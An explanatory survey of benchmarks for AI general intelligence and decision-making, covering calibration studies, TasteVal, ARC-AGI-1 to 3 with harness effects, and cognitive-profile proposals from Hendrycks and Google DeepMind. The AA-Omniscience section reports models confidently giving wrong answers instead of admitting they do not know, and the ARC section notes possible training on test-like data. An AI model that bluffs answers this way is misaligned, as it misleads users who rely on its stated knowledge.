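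Jev's calibration looks much worse when the right answer is a set of probabilities. Duan and colleagues wrote 100 problems in which the chances of four options could be calculated from the numbers given. Jev picked the most likely option every time, but gave it an average probability of 89 percent, when the true average was 36 percent. The language models that reasoned before answering had errors of less than half a percentage point. The main benchmark can miss this weakness because each of its questions has one correct answer, and the calibration error is calculated only from the option the model chose.

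The difference matters whenever the best choice depends on more than which outcome is most likely. In the trip to the station, walking is worth 6 and the bus is worth 10 times the chance of a clear road. If that chance is 55 percent, the bus is worth 5.5 and the traveller should walk. A model that estimated the chance at 89 percent would be right that a clear road is the more likely outcome. But it would calculate the bus's value as 8.9 and choose the bus over walking.

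Decision models also do best when the evidence is in the text. SII-Decision-27B and Kev-27B, a larger relative of Kev-0.8B, were the two most accurate systems on questions about long documents. In medicine, finance and law, where the answer may depend on knowledge outside the text, the best decision model scored three to six points below the best language model.

### Why good single choices may not add up

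Duan and colleagues then tested Jev on τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran the original agent alone. In the new version, Jev chose each action and DeepSeek-V4-Flash filled in the details.

| | Original agent | With Jev choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Median time | 267 seconds | 161 seconds |
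| Time exceeded by the slowest 5% | 696 seconds | 816 seconds |

The typical task took much less time, but more tasks failed and the slowest ones took even longer, because a wrong choice often led to repeated searches and attempts to recover.

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 13 turns, about the average in this test, and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each turn right 98 percent of the time completes 77 percent of its tasks, and one that gets each turn right 97 percent of the time completes only 67 percent. These figures are close to the measured ones, but the calculation is rough, because an agent can recover from some mistakes and one mistake makes others more likely. A test of single decisions gives every system the same situations, so it leaves out those that an agent's own mistakes create during a task.

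An agent can also understand its situation and still choose badly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested AI systems on 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings. They asked each system what to do next and, separately, asked factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked. Jev chose a correct action 76 percent of the time, and GPT-6.1, which reasons before answering, did so 88 percent of the time. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 percent of wrong actions came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

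These systems rarely misread a situation, so most of their mistakes were bound to come when they had the facts right. GPT-6.1, for example, got every fact right in 94 percent of the situations. It still chose wrongly more often when it got a fact wrong, about 30 percent of the time compared with 10 percent when it had the facts right. The factual questions may also have missed something that the decision required.

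Li and colleagues ran two further experiments that are more informative. In the first, they generated situations where the answers to the factual questions fully determined the right action. Some models could answer all these questions, and could also choose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both at once. A short program that applied the rules to the models' own answers chose correctly at least 96 percent of the time. In the second experiment, set in the simulated household, telling Jev the next intermediate goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it extra facts raised it by at most 5. Jev often seems to have lacked a plan rather than information.

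### Choosing experiments

Research is a harder test of a series of decisions, because each experiment takes resources and its result should affect the choice of the next one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models make these decisions on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is always the same, so a model can't gain an advantage by being better at programming.

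Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency by how much computation a researcher's experiments use to reach a given score. They recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, meaning it needed about 43 percent as much computation to reach the same score. The best model's efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

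The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Even the lower end is above the human standard. This is strong evidence that a current system can make good use of feedback over a series of costly decisions, at least within AI research.

Models may be worse at deciding which research is worth doing, which TasteVal doesn't test because it gives them the problem. Anthropic's similarly named benchmark, TASTE, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers judged which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers, according to Anthropic. However, TASTE scores agreement with experts rather than results, so if a model had better judgment than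 the experts, its disagreements with them would still count as errors.

Researchers can also test a model's decisions by having it forecast an event before it happens and comparing the forecast with the outcome. Duan and colleagues used an early version of SII-Decision-27B to play individual voters in the 2024 US presidential election and added up their votes. The simulation got most states right but was less accurate about the candidates' vote shares. The election was over before the model existed, so this tests whether the simulated voters resemble real ones, but not whether the model can forecast.

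### When to decline to answer

A system that doesn't know something can guess or say that it doesn't know. Which is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining to answer scores 0. Guessing is then better only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the chance has to be above 75 percent. Many benchmark scores, including JEVal's accuracy score, give no points for either a wrong answer or a refusal, so the best policy is always to guess.

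Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing directly with a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of such questions in November, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

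A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't make a model the better decision-maker overall. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. Out of 100 questions, a model that knows 90 answers and guesses wrong on half of the rest makes 5 mistakes, while one that knows 40 and guesses wrong on a tenth of the rest makes 6, despite its lower rate. Still, the differences in the rate are too large to ignore. Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than experts did, but it often answered when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

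### How much of the formal idea the tests capture

Legg and Hutter's definition calls for a very wide range of environments in which earlier actions affect what happens later. The sampled test has both features, but the most advanced agent Legg and Veness tested with it was MC-AIXI. The later tests cover much stronger systems, but each lacks part of what the definition requires. JEVal covers a wide range of subjects, but each question ends with the answer, so the answer has no effect on what happens later. In Agentick, earlier actions do affect later ones, but only within 37 tasks that its designers picked. TasteVal tests decisions with serious consequences in only one field.

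The C-test may improve on the formula by measuring the difficulty at which a system begins to fail, so getting more easy problems right can't make up for failing the hard ones. In the formula's weighted sum, the simplest environments can decide the result, as they did for the specialist and the generalist. The anytime test also gives harder environments a larger role than the original formula does. Applying the C-test's approach to interactive tasks would bring it closer to the definition, and Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step.

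Nobody can combine the existing results into even a rough universal intelligence score, because the formula requires every result to be on the same scale, from 0 to 1. Agentick compares an agent with a purpose-built program, TasteVal compares it with the best of a few experts, JEVal counts correct answers, and the C-test measures difficulty in bits. To add these up, someone would first have to decide how many correct answers on JEVal equal halving the cost of an experiment.

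## Should general intelligence be measured by how efficiently a system learns?

Efficient learning is an important part of general intelligence, but measuring it alone leaves out how much a system can do. The benchmarks described so far mostly score what a system achieves, regardless of how much preparation it had. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that this is a mistake, because developers can raise a system's score by giving it more preparation.

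### How developers buy skill

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen, along with the right action, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. This program hardly generalizes. But if its developers can generate unlimited examples of a video game, they can fill its memory so densely that it always finds a close match and plays well. The extra data doesn't help it play a different game.

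Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which could play only a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. It beat top human players after practicing for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Once the public could play against it, non-champion players took only a few days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in AI systems, because a person who plays chess well must have learned to do so. Chollet therefore treats intelligence as the process of gaining skill, and skill as the product of that process.

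### Chollet's definition

By Chollet's definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it turns a little knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that require it to generalize. Each task contributes roughly

value × skill × difficulty of generalization ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen scope of tasks. The value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system has before it practices, and experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice. If a fast learner needs 10 lessons and a slow one needs 100, the formula counts only 10 lessons for the fast learner, even if it sits through all 100. The difficulty of generalization is the share of the solution that is still missing after one combines the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that handles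 the practice examples.

Prior knowledge, experience and difficulty are each measured as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 100 bits long and three systems reach the same skill. The last column is difficulty divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience.

| | Prior knowledge | Experience | Difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
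| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Prepared system | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |

The prepared system's score is about a twentieth of the fast learner's, although both do the task equally well. Built-in knowledge lowers the score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by leaving less to generalize about.

The formula treats simplicity differently from Legg and Hutter's score. In Chollet's example, a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but the next number, −0.1, is also labeled "true". A longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that being ready for surprises takes more information than summarizing the past. The example shows only that the simplest rule can fail, because if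 −0.1 had been labeled "false", the simple rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

Nobody can compute this formula either, since it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet accepts that it also depends on the choice of tasks. He considers human intelligence itself specialized. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all intelligence and proposes measuring AI against people, on tasks that matter to people.

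### Learning quickly and doing well

Everyday usage partly supports the definition. Chen notes that people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for being a "walking encyclopedia". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive idea.

That doubt seems justified. A patient who needs an operation would choose an experienced surgeon over a student who learns twice as fast, and much of the surgeon's advantage is good judgment. A fast learner may also stop improving early. Chollet allows for this by comparing learning speed only between systems that reach the same level of skill, so an evaluator has to report that level too. Yudkowsky's ratio of optimization power to resources has a similar weakness.

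In practice, the two approaches differ mainly in how they score well-prepared systems. Legg and Hutter's score already rewards fast learning, because an agent that takes longer to understand its environment usually collects less reward. But it gives the same credit to an agent that knew the answer from the start. As with Block's machine, though, no real agent could store all the answers for a wide enough set of environments, so only good learners will do well.

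### Adaptation and the Survival Game

Other researchers besides Chollet also put adaptation at the center of intelligence. Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, which means a system must act before it has all the facts and before it has finished thinking. AIXI has unlimited time to compute, so it never has to act before it has finished thinking. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also treats intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". This is a high standard, because a scientist has to decide what is worth finding out as well as learn from the results.

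Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, measure adaptation with a test called the Survival Game. A system keeps attempting a problem until it succeeds, and its score is the number of failed attempts. They took the idea from natural selection, in which a species must find a way to survive a threat before it dies out.

The average number of failures can be infinite even if the system eventually solves every problem. Suppose it solves half of its problems after 1 failure, a quarter after 2, an eighth after 4, and so on. Each group adds half a failure to the average, and there are infinitely many groups, so the average is infinite. Zhan and colleagues place such a system at the "limited" level, which they compare to blindly trying every possible answer. At the "capable" level, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. At the "autonomous" level,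 both are finite, so the system reliably succeeds after a manageable number of failures.

They found that the AI of early 2025 was autonomous at recognizing handwritten digits but mostly limited in vision, search and language. They extended the trend in model size and estimated that general language tasks would need a model with 10^26 parameters, and that hardware would take 70 years to support one that large. The estimate assumes that developers improve models only by making them larger. Developers also change how they train models and how they manage the models' memory, and in 2026 these changes contributed to very fast progress on Chollet's own tests.

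The Survival Game also does not correct for preparation. A system that had memorized all the answers would never fail, so it would get the best possible score without learning anything.

### The first two ARC tests

Chollet's paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. A test taker sees about three pairs of colored grids, and the same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to move one shape until it touches another. The test taker must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The tasks require only what some psychologists call core knowledge, meaning basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with. Each task has its own rule, so remembering answers to other tasks doesn't help.

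ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the format of the first version, but the rules interact or apply in sequence, and a typical task takes a person five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch that every task had been solved by at least two people and that AI reasoning systems scored in single digits. The human result doesn't show how well a typical person does. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation tasks of the first version.

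AI systems have since nearly solved both tests. As of November 2026, ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on the first and 95.8 percent on the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the third version, suggests that some of this skill may come from developers training models on similar puzzles, deliberately or not. A model can invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers, train on the reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The report cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta when given a grid of numbers. ARC uses this color code, but the testers hadn't told the model about it. This shows that the model had seen ARC data in training, though not how much that contributed to its score on private tasks.

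Specialized systems have improved too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25 percent, up from the previous winner's 24.03 percent. The winning programs run offline, without a large commercial model. By Chollet's argument, the people who designed the program for the test deserve part of the credit for such a score.

### Games without instructions

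In 2019 Chollet thought the format was too restrictive, and suggested an interactive test that would measure how much feedback a system needs. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a test of this kind. It has 135 simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. In one game, the player must discover that one key rotates a container and another pours paint, and that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

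The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They checked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the two games were probably too similar. The designers keep 110 of the games private.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes to finish each level the first time it sees it:

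level score = (median person's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the median person to complete a level scores 25 percent on it. A system that needs five times as many, the most the testers allow, scores 4 percent. A system can score slightly above 100 percent on one level, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first.

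This makes a middling score hard to interpret. A system that matches the median person's efficiency but finishes only the first three of five levels scores 40 percent. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25 percent.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. But Chollet's definition also accounts for prior knowledge, and the number of actions doesn't show how much relevant knowledge a system already had. The test addresses this only by using games meant to be unfamiliar.

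### How people did

To set the human standard, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. According to the technical report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 games. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two players finished every level.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least one person solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored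 48 percent on these games.

The comparison with the "median person" is stricter than it sounds because the median includes only people who finished the level. The standard was originally the second-best player's result, but ARC Prize changed it after finding that an unlucky early choice could make that result impossible to match. This change and a higher limit on the score for a single level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

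### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's harness | 100% |

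These scores are from private games. The March result was very low even for this scoring method. A system that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using twice as many actions as the median person, would have scored about 1.7 percent.

The models of that spring could identify details but couldn't combine them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's review of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By its sixth move in the painting game, Opus 4.7 had worked out how to rotate the container and pour the paint, but it never worked out that it should line up the container first to copy the picture. Both models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 identified a game about combinations of keys as possibly Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball.

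According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where the objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. With the provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

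Astra was much less cost-efficient than people. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved.

### Why the harness mattered so much

The two Astra results come from the same model with different memory setups. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the history when it gets too long.

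OpenAI had studied the effect of these settings on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of a game grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to about a sixth.

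Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on the reasoning effort setting. With the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting. Astra could evidently work out the games, but with the standard harness it often failed to retain what it had worked out.

ARC Prize originally excluded special harnesses from its official results because their strategies may not transfer between games. In early tests, a harness that researchers had built using a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet later distinguished such custom-made tools from general settings that any customer can use, and accepted the general settings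 as long as testers report them and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results with both harnesses.

The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, though it may favor those that write good notes. Some of the progress over the summer may also have come from harnesses. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports a score of 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with 30.16 percent on the official leaderboard. If that result holds on games its developers had never seen, Opus 5 was already much closer to Astra than it appears in the table. But harnesses can't explain all of the progress, since OpenAI's best score with the standard one rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months.

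### What a full score means

ARC Prize says that Astra's result is meaningful progress but not proof of AGI. This is consistent with its statement at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Success at 55 games can't show that a system meets this definition, although failure at one kind of learning is enough to show that it doesn't. Aguilera Briones makes a related objection to the whole approach, that such a test may end up measuring aptitude for one type of puzzle.

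The low scores were also weaker evidence than they seemed. ARC Prize published its human results with the statement "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt," but part of the gap between AI and people came from a harness that discarded the models' own reasoning. Even so, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet told reporters in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI. Scores then rose about as fast as they could. The rise is strong evidence that AI can now learn unfamiliar rules from very little experience, at least in small games. It is weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games the models were trained on.

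These games also test decision-making. The player has to choose actions that will reveal the rules, build a model of the game, identify the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each move affects what is possible later. One could express the test in Legg and Hutter's terms by giving a reward at the end of each level and reducing it for every action taken. The total reward would then measure decision-making strength over a set of unfamiliar environments. The designers set the goal and the player only has to infer it, although ARC Prize calls this ability "goal-setting".

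The games leave out other parts of good judgment. They involve no chance, so once the player knows the rules, it never has to weigh a likely gain against an unlikely disaster. The player can usually recover from a mistake with only a few extra moves. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed goals and a narrow format, unlike most problems in the real world.

TBPN Digest (2026) reported in March that work on a fourth version of the benchmark had begun and that ARC Prize planned a fifth. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. In late November, its leaderboard still covered only the first three versions.

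## Can tests of human cognition measure general intelligence in AI?

Tests of human cognition can reveal abilities that an AI system lacks, but adding up the results doesn't give a reliable measure of general intelligence. The best models can now learn the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people do, but a system could do that and still be unable to remember next week what it learned today. Psychologists have long had lists of cognitive abilities, with tests for each, and two groups of researchers have adapted these lists into standards for AGI.

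### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme was an earlier attempt to compare AI with people across many tasks. It grades narrow and general systems separately. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 an "emerging" general system, meaning it was about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

Morris and colleagues' scheme requires a general system to perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but doesn't specify which tasks. Two evaluators could therefore choose different tasks and give the same system different grades. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* presents the 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI* as building on the scheme by replacing the "wide range" with a list of ten abilities.

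### The theory behind the ten abilities

In that paper, Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who are good at recalling word lists also tend to be good at recalling stories, but are not especially good at rotating shapes in their heads. Factor analysis groups the two recall tests under one ability and the shape test under another.

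After a century of such studies, psychologists arrived at a hierarchy. Narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture or linking a name to a face, belong to broad abilities, such as visual processing or memory, which in turn belong to general intelligence. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this design, explicitly or not. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the best-validated model of human intelligence, but also cite published criticisms of it.

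They leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They also leave out specialized professional knowledge. A system that met their standard might therefore be unable to do many jobs.

### How GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. The table gives one example of a task for each ability.

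| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
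| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Pick the higher of two notes | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the points for each ability among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. An evaluator judges whether the system can do the tasks for each narrower ability and awards all, some or none of its points.

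There is no fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. A good result on one dataset usually isn't enough to earn the points. Evaluators should reword questions or invent similar ones, in case developers trained the system on the originals. This makes the score harder to game, but graders may disagree, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable.

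GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and 23 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics, vision and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Users can partly make up for this by including a long record of past work in the model's input, or by letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness. They also argue that long records take a lot of computation to process and won't suffice for tasks that build on weeks of experience.

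As of August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 2026 models have no official scores. Other tests suggest that some of the gaps have closed. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 lost two points for induction and one for adaptation (inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback). Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC tests as on-the-spot reasoning, so a model with a full score on ARC-AGI-3 would probably earn most of these missing points. Models needed an enormous improvement to solve ARC-AGI-3, but even all three points would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60. ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about the largest gap, long-term memory storage, because a model can solve a game without retaining anything until the next week.

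### What an average hides

Suppose an evaluator gives two systems a score out of 100 for each of the ten abilities.

| | Long-term memory storage | Each of the other nine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 5 | 95 | 86 |
| System Y | 86 | 86 | 86 |

The averages are equal, but a company that needed help with a month-long project would want system Y, because system X would do excellent work each day but forget nearly everything by the next morning. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system scoring 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores, known as a cognitive profile, with the total.

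They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. Their total score doesn't work this way, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would fit the comparison better. System Y would score 86 and system X about 71. But GPT-5 would score zero, the same as a system that could do nothing, which is too harsh.

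No single formula suits every purpose, because some weaknesses matter more than others. A deaf person would lose most or all of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence. A failure to store memories is more serious, but it doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence either. Henry Molaison, known as patient H.M., lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. He couldn't live independently, yet his IQ remained above average. So a score of 100 may be good evidence that a system is generally intelligent, but a lower score is weaker evidence that it isn't.

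A profile only partly solves the problem, because each of its ten scores is also a total. For memory retrieval, GPT-5 gets 4 out of 6 points for fluency, which is how readily it produces ideas and words, and 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up facts. The combined score of 4 out of 10 looks like moderate ability.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different list of ten abilities, which they call faculties, and no overall score. Eight are basic:

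- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, which include planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the basic faculties at once.

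The two lists differ in emphasis. *A Definition of AGI* makes speed a tenth of the score, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a whole faculty, while *A Definition of AGI* gives theory of mind 2 points and spreads other social skills among knowledge and vision. Both groups drew on research into human cognition but didn't arrive at the same ten abilities, so choosing a list requires the same kind of judgment as choosing a set of environments.

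Burnell and colleagues also criticize earlier proposals, including *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking solid comparisons with people. In their plan, evaluators would test each faculty with several tasks in different formats. The tasks would be private, so that models couldn't have seen the answers, and an independent group would check the tasks and results. A large sample of adults would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample would represent the population, except that everyone in it would have finished secondary school. A system's result for each faculty would be the share of these people it outperformed.

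A system's results depend on the comparison group and on the tools it can use. Levels of AGI compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill. Few people can program, so a system that programs better than most of the public might still rank below most programmers. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never use the model on its own. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model seems more intelligent with better software around it.

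They describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but fewer than half of people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share must be larger. A system just above the median on every faculty would be more evenly capable than most people, though nearly everyone might beat it on at least one.

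### What the competition produced

Burnell and colleagues found few good tests for several of the faculties, so Google DeepMind ran a competition in March and April on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Burnell and colleagues announced that it would offer $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

One winner in the executive functions category was Turn Bench, a set of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-creator zxsimon, describes a game in which the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. The goal changes partway through. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small model, had spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and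 kept building. In a creature-battling game, Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking the bad ones. By then the rules had reversed, and it didn't explore again.

A test of knowledge would miss these failures of decision-making. But the human comparison group was five people, who found the battle games trivial, so the results can't be converted into percentiles. zxsimon also acknowledges that scores may change with the wording of the instructions, and that success in the games may not carry over to real work.

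One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models act on their own uncertainty. According to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation, the winners tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. They measured how accurate each model's confidence was and whether the model declined to answer when unsure. The press release gives no scores.

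Other researchers have built tests of the same faculties. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has 452 items in five main tasks, one for each competition category, and requires models to assess themselves on every item. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a test of whether a model that solves a problem can also identify which given facts it needed.

The competition produced useful parts of a profile. The profiles Burnell and colleagues published are of hypothetical systems, and no profile comparing a real model with a representative sample of adults on all ten faculties seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In September, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests for general intelligence and reported that nobody had tested the model directly on some of the proposed dimensions.

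### Does a theory about people apply to machines?

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another. It groups abilities by the correlations between test scores, and these correlations may reflect things that people share, such as similar brains and years of schooling. Machines have neither, so their abilities may be grouped differently.

This affects how much one can infer from a short test. A psychologist who finds that someone has a large vocabulary can reasonably guess that the person has a working memory for new events, because nearly everyone does. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and zero for storing new memories, so the same guess would have been wrong. An evaluator has to test a machine on many things that a psychologist can take for granted. (Whether AI systems have a general factor of their own is a separate statistical question.)

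Tests for people also leave out what everyone can do. A question that every adult answers correctly doesn't show how adults differ, so test designers tend to drop it, but a machine might fail it. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a benchmark from November that addresses this with 544 prompts, which check whether models can answer simple everyday questions correctly every time and not just once.

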